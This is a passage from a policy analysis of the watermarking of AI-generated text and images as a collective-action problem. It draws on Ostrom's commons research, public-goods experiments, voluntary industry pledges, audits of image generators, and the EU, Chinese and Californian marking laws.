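The biologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with the example of a pasture open to all. Each herder gains the whole value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone. Hardin applied the same argument to pollution. A factory owner has little reason to keep a stream clean, because treating his waste costs him more than his share of the damage. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail, and proposed measures such as taxes, which he called "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" by the people affected. The expected penalty plays this role in the five-developer game.

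Ostrom argued that people in such a situation can sometimes solve the problem themselves, and in *Crowding out Citizenship* (2000) she objected to policies that presume outside authorities must solve every problem of collective action. She had collected cases of fishing villages, irrigation systems and forests that their users had managed well for long periods, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight design principles that the lasting ones seemed to share. She argued that such rules reduce uncertainty about what others will do, which lets trust and reciprocity grow.

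Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against later research. They read 91 studies and recorded, for 77 cases, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the eight principles in two. The table shows success rates calculated from their counts, and its last column applies each principle to marking.

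| Principle | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent | Marking by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 79% | 8% | Anyone can release a model or publish a page |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 71% | 36% | One crawl has limits, the web does not |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 80% | 0% | Marks suit images better than code or short text |
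| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 92% | 10% | Builders who mark nothing benefit equally from public marks |
| Users can help to change the rules | 74% | 27% | Developers can, most writers and publishers cannot |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 76% | 14% | Possible for images, difficult for text |
| Monitors answer to the users | 96% | 20% | Each developer checks its own text |
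| Penalties that rise with the offence | 65% | 25% | Little beyond refusing access to a detector |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 76% | 25% | A publisher has no obvious place to contest a false alarm |
| Government accepts the users' own rules | 68% | 30% | Mostly, though competition law may limit exclusion |
| Several layers of organisation | 68% | 36% | Companies, standards bodies and governments all have a part |

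Every principle is associated with success, and for all but the last the association is statistically significant at the 5% level. But some rows rest on few cases. Only five cases lacked rules that fit local conditions, and all five failed. Cox and colleagues also relied on what each study reported, and an association doesn't show which factor caused the other. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble.

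Marking clearly satisfies few of the principles, but that does not prove it will fail. Developers differ from villagers in ways that could help them. They are few, they have money and lawyers, and they can test one another's products remotely.

### Where the comparison breaks

The biggest difference is that communities that manage fisheries usually keep outsiders out, and the web has no way to do this. Suppose all five developers in the game mark perfectly, but open-weight models and newcomers produce 15% of generated text without marks. Filtering then recovers 74% of the benefit of universal marking if people write half of the corpus, and 36% if they write a tenth.

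Critics of Ostrom's first principle point out that loose boundaries can still work. Herders in the African Sahel share overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as needed, but they can find the people they negotiate with. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up the ability to set terms for whoever downloads it, and the person who runs it may be anonymous.

Publishers are also mostly anonymous, and there are millions of them. Marking avoids some of this difficulty because the developer's system adds the mark before a publisher sees the text, and the publisher only has to avoid editing the text heavily. The developers are therefore the ones who must agree, and they are a small group, at least while a few companies generate most of the text.

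Marking also does not necessarily divide the burden in proportion to the benefit. In one Andean irrigation system, each farmer helps to maintain the canals in proportion to the land he waters. With marking, the burden falls on the company whose chatbots write the most pages, because it has the most users to lose, while the benefit goes to whoever trains the most on web text. One company may be both, but a corpus builder with no chatbot benefits and bears none of the burden.

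The field evidence is strongest on monitoring, which is also the weakest point of marking. In successful communities, monitoring is often a by-product of ordinary work. Farmers in a Peruvian village irrigated one section at a time, so everyone could see who was taking water. When communities hire guards, it matters who the guards answer to. In one forest in Nepal, local households paid and supervised the guards, and timber cutting stayed under control. In another, local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over their work, and people were cutting too much by the end of the study.

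Outsiders can already check, to some extent, whether companies mark their images. For a 2026 test of social media labels, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated images and videos with popular AI tools and checked which files carried a signal. For text, the company being checked usually owns the only detector. Puccetti's central verifier would not change this, because it would have to accept each company's answer about its own text. Researchers have, however, designed tests that look for signs of a watermark without the key, by querying a model many times. An independent group that ran such tests regularly and answered to all the companies and corpus builders would most resemble the guards whom households paid.

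No such shared monitor exists for text, so the four developers in the pact described above have no reliable way to enforce it. A member could stop marking its output, and the others might not find out for months.

### Do penalties between equals work?

Even if developers could see who marks their output, they would still need a way to respond to those who don't. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had laboratory groups share a common resource. Some groups could talk and make agreements, some could only penalise one another, and some could talk once and then penalise. The same people played together for a number of rounds unknown to them, and could build reputations. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) point out that even selfish players may gain from punishing in this setting, because it improves their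 own results in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter therefore removed that motive from their experiments.

Fehr and Gächter put 112 non-economics students in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group received 1.6 in total. The returns in the marking game are almost the same. Each unit of cost returns 0.33 to the developer and 1.67 to all five developers together.

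In some rounds, members could see each other's contributions and assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Assigning points cost from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. A selfish player would never pay for this, and others would know it, so standard theory predicted no contributions with or without penalties.

| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without penalties | With penalties |
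|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Participants punished others even when they were unlikely to meet them again, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. In the fixed groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 penalty points on average. By the final round, 82.5% of people in fixed groups were contributing everything they had, whereas 53% of the same people gave nothing when they could not penalise one another.

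A few large AI companies resemble the fixed groups, since they deal with one another for years. They could respond to a company that stops marking by first publishing test results and then cutting off its access to their detectors, which would match the rising penalties in Ostrom's fifth principle. But the companies lack the correct list of each member's contributions that every participant in the experiment had. The participants were anonymous to one another, so anonymity alone did not prevent cooperation. Hidden contributions might have, since nobody would have known whom to penalize. Companies also have a commercial motive to accuse a rival, which the students sharing tokens did not have.

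Penalties may also work less well for marking than in Fehr and Gächter's game, where every token contributed adds the same value. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested penalties in a game where the value of a contribution depended on the total. Penalties did not increase cooperation or the yield from the shared resource, and communication worked better. Marking resembles this game, since the last developer to mark adds far more than the first. If the result carries over, developers would need to agree on what to do before penalties could help.

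### Weak rules from outside

Outside authorities could impose penalties that developers cannot arrange among themselves. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) tested the effect of a weak outside rule on 112 people in rural Colombia, in groups of eight. In each round, everyone chose how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, knowing that the group's total would muddy the local water. The group would do best if each person chose 1 month, but purely selfish people would each choose 6.

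At first nobody could talk, and people averaged a little over 4 months, so they were already holding back for the sake of the others. The researchers then let nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds, although their agreements were not binding. They gave the other five groups a quota of 1 month with occasional inspections. Inspections depended on a die roll, and the person inspected was drawn from a hat, so each person had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected per round. The fine was 100 points for each month over the quota, so the expected fine for an extra month was only 6.25 points. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would cut back slightly, from 6 months to 5, and earn more.

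The quota worked briefly. In the first round people collected for less than 2 months on average. Then they learned how seldom anyone paid a fine, and in the last three rounds they averaged 4.13 months, about the same as before the rule. They earned 366 points in those rounds, against 403 in the last three rounds without it. The groups that could talk cut their collecting from 4.39 months to 3.53, and their earnings rose from 370 to 471 points and stayed up.

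The firewood totals don't show how people's motives changed. Cardenas and colleagues calculated how many months a purely selfish person would have spent collecting in each round, given the choices of the other seven and the chance of a fine. Before the quota, people spent about 3.5 months less than that. By the end they spent only 1.7 months less, and four of the five groups were close to fully selfish. Those four groups earned 296 points a round at the end, down from 373 before the quota. The researchers concluded that the rule had crowded out people's concern for one another. The effect is not universal, since the fifth group went the other way, collecting little and earning 641 points.

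This suggests that a legal duty to mark could backfire if an authority rarely checks compliance. A developer that marks because it thinks it should, or because its staff and customers expect it, might come to treat a small expected fine as the price of stopping. How likely that is depends on why developers mark. One that has only ever acted in its own interest has no public spirit to lose, so a weak rule would make it slightly more likely to mark, as the standard theory predicts. The experiment also involved only five regulated groups of villagers playing a firewood game, and a company that breaks a law risks publicity that the players did not face.

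Cardenas and colleagues suggest that a government rule may keep its good effects if regulators develop it with the local groups it covers, because people then see breaking it as cheating their neighbours as well as the government. The EU's Code of Practice is a rough equivalent for marking.

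## What did developers do while marking was optional?

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026. Before that, developers outside China could mostly choose whether to mark their output, and the five-developer game suggests that many would leave marking to others. Nearly all of these developers left their text unmarked. Most large developers marked their images, but most small services did not.

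### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust. Eight more companies, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. The fifth commitment was to develop watermarks or records of origin for content their systems generated, and to offer tools for checking whether content came from those systems.

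This commitment covered only audio and visual content. Some press coverage, such as the German broadcaster DW's report *AI*, also listed text, but the written version in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) does not mention it. The pledge therefore did not help anyone building a text corpus, even if every company kept it.

The rest of the wording was also loose. In July the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and in September only to models more powerful than a company's own best. A company could therefore release a weaker image generator without marks and without breaking its commitment. The marking pledge also covered only systems introduced after the company had developed its watermark, and it set no deadline for developing one.

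Nobody could penalise a company that fell short of its voluntary commitments. *Tech Companies Agree to Develop Mechanisms for Identifying AI-Generated Works* (2024), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that many of the commitments repeated precautions the companies were already taking. It suggests giving AI companies the copyright in their models' output by default, so that they would profit from identifying it. This would disadvantage the people who use the models, and the comment concedes that a law could require marking without rewarding companies for it.

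Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, four of them about marking. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The companies averaged 53% across all the commitments, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

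Marking had the highest average score of the eight pledges, at 92%, but many companies earned a full score without doing anything. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% although it had no image or audio generator for the pledge to cover. Among the eight companies that did have such models, the average was 84%, and Apple scored zero. Six of these eight companies sat on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition.

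Even a score of 84% is weak evidence of how much content carried a mark. Wang and colleagues gave credit for public documents, so a company earned points by describing a system, regardless of how much of its output the system covered. They also note that most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have acted without disclosing it. Their main criticism is that the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did.

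### An audit of 50 image generators

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators from Google search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They requested at least two images from each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the metadata, ran every public detector they could find, and read the documentation and any available code.

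They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 services, or 38%. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images.

| Type of service | Tested | Any mark found | Marked consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own image model | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Calls a named company's model over the internet | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Runs an open model on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Sells other companies' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 2 |
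| All | 50 | 19 | 14 |

Twelve services used metadata and eight used a watermark (Gemini used both). The number using watermarks could be higher, because the researchers could not detect a private watermark that a company had never mentioned. Some services had no download button, and saving the image another way may have stripped its metadata.

Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had signed the White House pledge, and each company's own image service marked its images. Of the other 45 services, 14 did, but most of those 45 were small apps. Among the ten services that ran their own models, all four belonging to signatories marked their images, and so did four of the six others, including Midjourney and Runway. With so few cases, signing made no visible difference beyond that of being a large developer with its own model.

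Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large developers may mark images to keep generated content out of their social platforms and training data, or to protect their intellectual property. The audit cannot test this explanation, but it fits the private benefits described in the previous section.

Coverage has probably improved since. Nearly all the files in the September 2026 test of social media labels carried a standard signal. But that test took place after the EU duty began, and it left out the obscure apps where the 2025 audit found the fewest marks.

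### How marks disappear between a model and an app

Most of the apps in the audit ran a model that someone else had built. Services that named their model usually used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, both of which publish open-weight models. The two companies use a free watermarking library with some of their models, but the researchers found its watermark in only six services and did not find it in many others built on the same models.

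The library adds its watermark after the model generates an image, so whoever runs the model can skip that step, and an app developer who writes new software around the model may never have included it. Hugging Face also let visitors generate images directly on a model's page. None of the five such pages tested produced marked images, although two of them offered Stability AI's own models.

These services were under less pressure to mark their images than OpenAI or Google were. No administration had asked them to promise anything, and few of their users would have noticed whether they did. Nine of the 50 services put a visible label on their images, and five of those nine let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

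Rijsbosch and colleagues argue for building the watermark into the model itself, so that it stays in place unless someone makes the effort to remove it. Today, app developers have to add it themselves. Because so many apps depend on a handful of models, a few companies could make watermarking the default for most apps. No equivalent for text exists yet at scale. Google published SynthID-Text for anyone to use with open models, but each person who runs a model has to switch it on.

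### Images and text took different paths

Large developers began marking images early and kept improving the marks. Google put a SynthID watermark on pictures from its Imagen model in 2023. OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), in May 2026 the company added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its service for other software developers. It also opened a page where anyone can check an image, although at launch the page recognised only images made with OpenAI's tools.

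Text marking lagged far behind. Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), which compared eight developers in November 2025, lists Google as the only one of the five American companies that marked text. It found no text marks at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. It credits the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, with text marks because a national standard required them to label generated content, so they are not evidence of voluntary marking.

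Gemini's share of use gives a rough idea of how much Google's marks could have done alone. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports a survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which half of consumers used ChatGPT and about 40% used Gemini. Claude came fifth with about 10%, behind Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. The five shares add up to at least 120%, since many people use several services, so Gemini accounts for at most a third of the total. If Gemini had also written a third of the generated text on the web, Google's marks would have caught about 24% of all generated text there, at the survival and detection rates of the earlier worked example. In a corpus that is half human-written, this recovers about a seventh of what perfect marks would. Only Google had the key, so only Google could have done the filtering.

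Consumer surveys are a rough guide to who writes the web because they miss website builders that produce pages in bulk. The estimate also favours Google by ignoring text that people passed through a second model. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five texts with a public version of SynthID-Text, and the detector recognised four of them. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase and to summarise each text, and the detector recognised none of the ten results. The sample is tiny, but ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, was adding no mark of its own to the text it rewrote.

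Apart from Gemini's output, almost none of the generated text that reached the web in those years carries a watermark. This gap is permanent because developers cannot add watermarks to pages that others have already published.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had been debating the tool for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the article, releasing it would have taken little more than pressing a button.

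Part of the explanation was commercial. In the April 2023 survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users objected to watermarks, 69% of users expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. A separate survey for OpenAI that month found that people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes both results from the Journal in *4th August 2024* and concludes that watermarking would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model.

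OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described the watermark as highly accurate and able to withstand local changes such as paraphrasing. But people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It had put audio and images first because it thought they carried higher risks.

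The objection about evasion matters for catching cheats but hardly at all for filtering a corpus. The concern about second-language writers partly applies to filtering. Filtering would not lead to accusations, but it would remove more of these writers' work than of other people's, and models would learn less from them. Neither objection explains why OpenAI did not use the watermark privately to clean its own training data, and the company has not said whether it considered doing so.

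OpenAI was also studying signed metadata for text. Copied text loses its metadata, so this method would have protected training data less well than the watermark OpenAI had already built.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Since 1994, websites have used another voluntary sign, a file called robots.txt, to list which crawlers may visit and which pages they should leave alone. A crawler is supposed to read the file first, but nothing forces it to obey. The official specification, published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access control.

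Many more sites began to use the file against AI companies once they realised what crawlers were collecting. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined some 14,000 web domains that supply three large training sets. Within about a year, sites had closed off more than 5% of all the text in one of these sets, C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These figures measure what sites asked for, not whether AI companies complied. A company that respects the file loses some of the best human writing on the web, which companies that ignore it can still collect.

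In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analysed 40 days of visits to their university's websites by 130 crawlers that identified themselves, and varied the sites' robots.txt files to see how the crawlers reacted. Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in mid-2025. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about crawlers, but its figures are consistent with the university's.

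Monitoring was the scheme's strength. Every visit leaves a line in the site's own log, so a publisher can see with no extra work which named crawlers break the rules, much like the farmers who watched each other irrigate. But a crawler can lie about its name. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding its identity to reach sites that had barred it. Perplexity disputed this, but Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of trusted crawlers and began blocking the traffic it said was disguised.

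The file provides no penalties, so the penalty in that case came from a private company that could refuse access. Corpus builders have no equivalent power over a developer that doesn't mark its text. A publisher can at least use its log to count the visits it asked a crawler not to make, but corpus builders have no such record, and unmarked generated text looks like any other text.

### A pledge with a trade association behind it

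The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was more organised than either robots.txt or the White House commitments. The American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept the programme's codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. In its first years, though, companies reported on themselves, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

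Because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, outsiders could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, found that members did not clean up faster than other chemical companies, and found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that plants owned by members raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by others.

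The same two researchers found in a separate study that members had far fewer industrial accidents. An accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary code may therefore work where it helps companies do what they already have reason to do. Visible abuse of an image generator can embarrass its owner within hours, which gives the owner a reason to prevent it. Unmarked text is more like pollution because it slightly weakens everybody's next model.

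Responsible Care also suggests why a signature alone is poor evidence that a company will keep its commitment. Companies with a bad record or a famous name may gain the most from joining, because membership reassures the public. The association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems, but the White House commitments never added such a requirement.

### The case for voluntary marking

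Voluntary action still achieved things that a law could not have produced quickly. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act. According to InfoQ (2026), developers had converged on C2PA for images, audio and video by 2026. OpenAI even uses Google's image watermark, although the two companies compete for the same users. Lawmakers who wanted interoperable marks could point to a standard that already worked.

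Voluntary marking also benefits from a concentrated market. The few assistants in MIDiA's survey reach most people who use AI, and one decision by their owners can change what millions of users produce. If the five companies behind those assistants had marked text as readily as images, the small apps would have mattered much less. Voluntary marking also let Google test a text watermark on real users before anyone had to deploy one, which removed much of the worry about quality.

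But companies made most of this progress where they had the strongest reasons to act, and where a text corpus gains least. Early marking helped builders of image datasets, but builders of text corpora had only one company's watermark, which they could not read.

### Companies that knew a law was coming

Even this record isn't purely voluntary. In 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, which set a later start date for mandatory marking, and California passed its own marking law for images, audio and video. Any company that added marks after that may have been preparing to comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their audit after the EU had adopted its requirement, so their 38% could overstate what developers would have done without it.

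The prospect of regulation may also have delayed marking, if companies waited to see what the rules would require before paying for a system that might not satisfy them. Nemecek and colleagues argue that political uncertainty discouraged investment in the United States, where the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place, but the administration that had asked for them had left office.

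OpenAI added a second kind of mark to its images in May 2026, less than three months before the EU duty began. It presented the mark as a safety measure, but the coming duty may also have been a reason. In June it backed the EU's Code of Practice, which it had helped to develop, and cited its work on marking since 2024 as evidence of its commitment.

The companies have been more explicit about why they mark text. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it introduced the watermark to comply with the AI Act and applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI gave the same legal reason when it extended marking to text, in the EU only, in October 2026, more than three years after it had a working watermark.

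## Does a legal duty get more content marked?

Both companies cite Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which made marking mandatory for any company that offers a generative AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. China has required marking since September 2025, and California's requirement took effect in the same week as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The EU's rule matters most for text corpora because it has led companies to put marks in the words themselves.

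### Who must mark what

The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. Their systems must mark the audio, images, video and text they generate in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that the content was generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost and the type of content into account. A company that builds a writing app on another company's model is the provider of that app. It can rely on the model's watermark but is still responsible if that watermark is missing.

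Article 50(2) exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and those that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This exempts a grammar checker but not a tool that turns three bullet points into an article. It is less clear whether a chatbot that rewrites a clumsy paragraph is exempt, since it may change most of the words but none of the meaning. Companies can avoid deciding such cases one by one by watermarking everything a model writes.

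Organisations that use AI systems have a separate, much narrower duty. Barnes & Thornburg explain that these organisations must disclose that text is AI-generated only if they publish it to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. They are exempt if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. Most generated web pages, such as product descriptions and travel guides, therefore need no visible label. Their only sign of origin, if they have one, will be the provider's watermark.

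The marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

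The European Commission published guidelines on the duty in July 2026. Another firm, William Fry, points out that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Code of Practice is a set of instructions for meeting this duty. According to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance, because the authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. A provider can therefore choose how to mark its content, but it has to mark it, which the White House commitments did not require.

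Six independent experts drafted the Code in a process that began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Even so, signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The provider section of *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mandatory measures, which signatories "will" take, from optional ones, which they "may" take or are "encouraged" to take. Signatories will use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Free-standing text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough.

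Very short text needs no mark, and the Code sets the threshold at about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. When Visokay and colleagues measured how much of the web is AI-generated, they included pages of about 80 words or more. A generated page of 100 words would therefore count in their estimate, but the AI provider would have no duty to mark it.

Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests. The Code lets companies restrict the detector for free-standing text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and universities, while the technology remains unreliable. A company that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises old marks. This helps corpus builders, who may find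 a page years after someone generated it.

By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, embed a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use, build a shared detector that any signatory may join, or find something equivalent. The signpost would help a corpus builder most. If software can read it without a secret key, the builder knows that the page is probably generated and may not need to query the detector. But in plain text the signpost would itself have to be a kind of watermark, and watermarks that anyone can read are less robust. A company could also meet the deadline with the query method, without ever embedding a signpost.

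The Code sets no numerical target. Signatories must measure how often their detectors fail on content of different lengths and subjects, and after changes such as paraphrasing. They may use their own benchmarks until official ones exist. One provider's watermark could survive paraphrasing one time in five and another's four times in five, and both providers could say that they had done what was technically feasible.

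### Who signed

The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the section on labelling by users of AI systems, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which together run the five most popular assistants in the consumer survey described earlier. Black Forest Labs, whose open-weight image models are used in many small apps, also signed.

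Amazon, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the providers on the list. Their absence doesn't show that they leave content unmarked, because the Act binds them if they offer generative systems in the EU. The total of 103 signatories is also a poor measure of how much text will carry a mark. It counts Barcelona's provincial council and Lufthansa the same as OpenAI, and about half of the signatories are small and recent companies.

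### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an amendment in 2025 delayed its start and added duties for platforms.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is text covered? | Yes | Yes | No, only images, audio and video |
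| Main form of mark | Watermark, plus signed metadata in files | Visible label, plus a record in the file's metadata | Hidden disclosure in the content or its metadata |
| Must platforms keep marks? | No, the Code only encourages it | They must check files for marks and label what they find | Large ones may not knowingly strip them from January 2027 |
| Who enforces? | National authorities and EU bodies | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | The attorney general and local government lawyers |
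| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Set by existing laws, with no separate fine | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |

China's rules cover text, but copying easily removes the marks they require. The visible label can appear beside the text on the chatbot's screen instead of in the text, in which case copying a paragraph leaves the label behind. The metadata is in the file, so it isn't copied with the text either. Providers that offer a download or copy button must include the label in the output, but the user can then quickly delete a line that reads "generated by AI". The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

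China makes up for some of this by placing duties on platforms and their users. Users must declare generated content when they publish it. The platform must check the file's metadata for a record that the content was generated, and label the post if it finds one. If it finds no record but detects other signs of generation, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content. It must also write its own record into the metadata. If the crawler saves these labels, a corpus builder could use them even when the developer's mark is gone. But the "suspected" labels are the platform's guesses, so they are prone to error like the output of any classifier.

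California's law applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. A developer that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in 2025 that small apps were running open image models without the watermark that came with them, and this rule addresses that problem. The law does not cover text, so it does not help protect a text corpus.

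### What companies changed

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. Its help pages now list 19 models with text watermarks. At least 10 of them are older than the newest generation, including Claude Opus 3, from 2024. The marks also appear when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. Anthropic applies the watermark inside the model, so a company that builds a website generator on Claude gets marked text without doing anything.

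OpenAI chose a narrower approach. It added a watermark to generated audio on 31 July, two days before the duty began, but Search Engine Journal reported that its provenance page did not yet list text as a supported format in August. On 5 October it announced plans to mark text and code generated in the EU. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) attributes this step to the EU's new rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the rollout as phased and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

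*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex mark text for eligible users in the EU, though OpenAI has not said what makes output eligible. Elsewhere they add no mark by default. Software companies using OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

Google was already marking text from the Gemini app and website before the duty applied. It signed the Code on 24 July. According to Search Engine Journal, Google is also working with five partners, including OpenAI and Apple, to make watermarks compatible across companies' systems.

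By a rough calculation, this may have raised the marked share of new generated text from about 33% to 48%. The calculation assumes that each product's share of generated text on the web matches its share of use in the consumer survey described earlier (50 for ChatGPT, 40 for Gemini and 10 for Claude, out of about 120), and that 15% of ChatGPT's text comes from the EU. If marks survive and detectors find them at the rates in the earlier worked example, a corpus builder with access to all three detectors would catch about 35% of new generated text. In a corpus that is half human-written, that would give about a fifth of the benefit of perfect marks, up from a seventh with Gemini's marks alone.

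If OpenAI marked all of ChatGPT's text, the marked share would be 83% and the recovered benefit about 43%. On these assumptions, corpus builders lose more from OpenAI's decision to mark text only in the EU than they have gained from the law so far. Meta and Microsoft have signed the Code, and marking text from their assistants would raise both figures.

### How much of the change the law explains

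In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of five American developers marked AI-generated text. Within a year, two more had announced text marks, and both cited the AI Act as their reason. Two months after the duty began, OpenAI released the watermark it had long withheld.

Anthropic might have adopted a tested watermarking method without any law, though it has not said so. Google published its text watermark and a test of its effect on quality in 2024, and Anthropic, which uses a version of the method, cites that test. A company that worried about quality in 2023 had less reason to worry by 2026.

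The EU's duty accounts for less of the marking of images, because OpenAI and most other large developers were already marking them before it began. California's law also covers images, so any recent improvement can't be credited to the EU alone. California's law doesn't cover text, so text doesn't have this problem.

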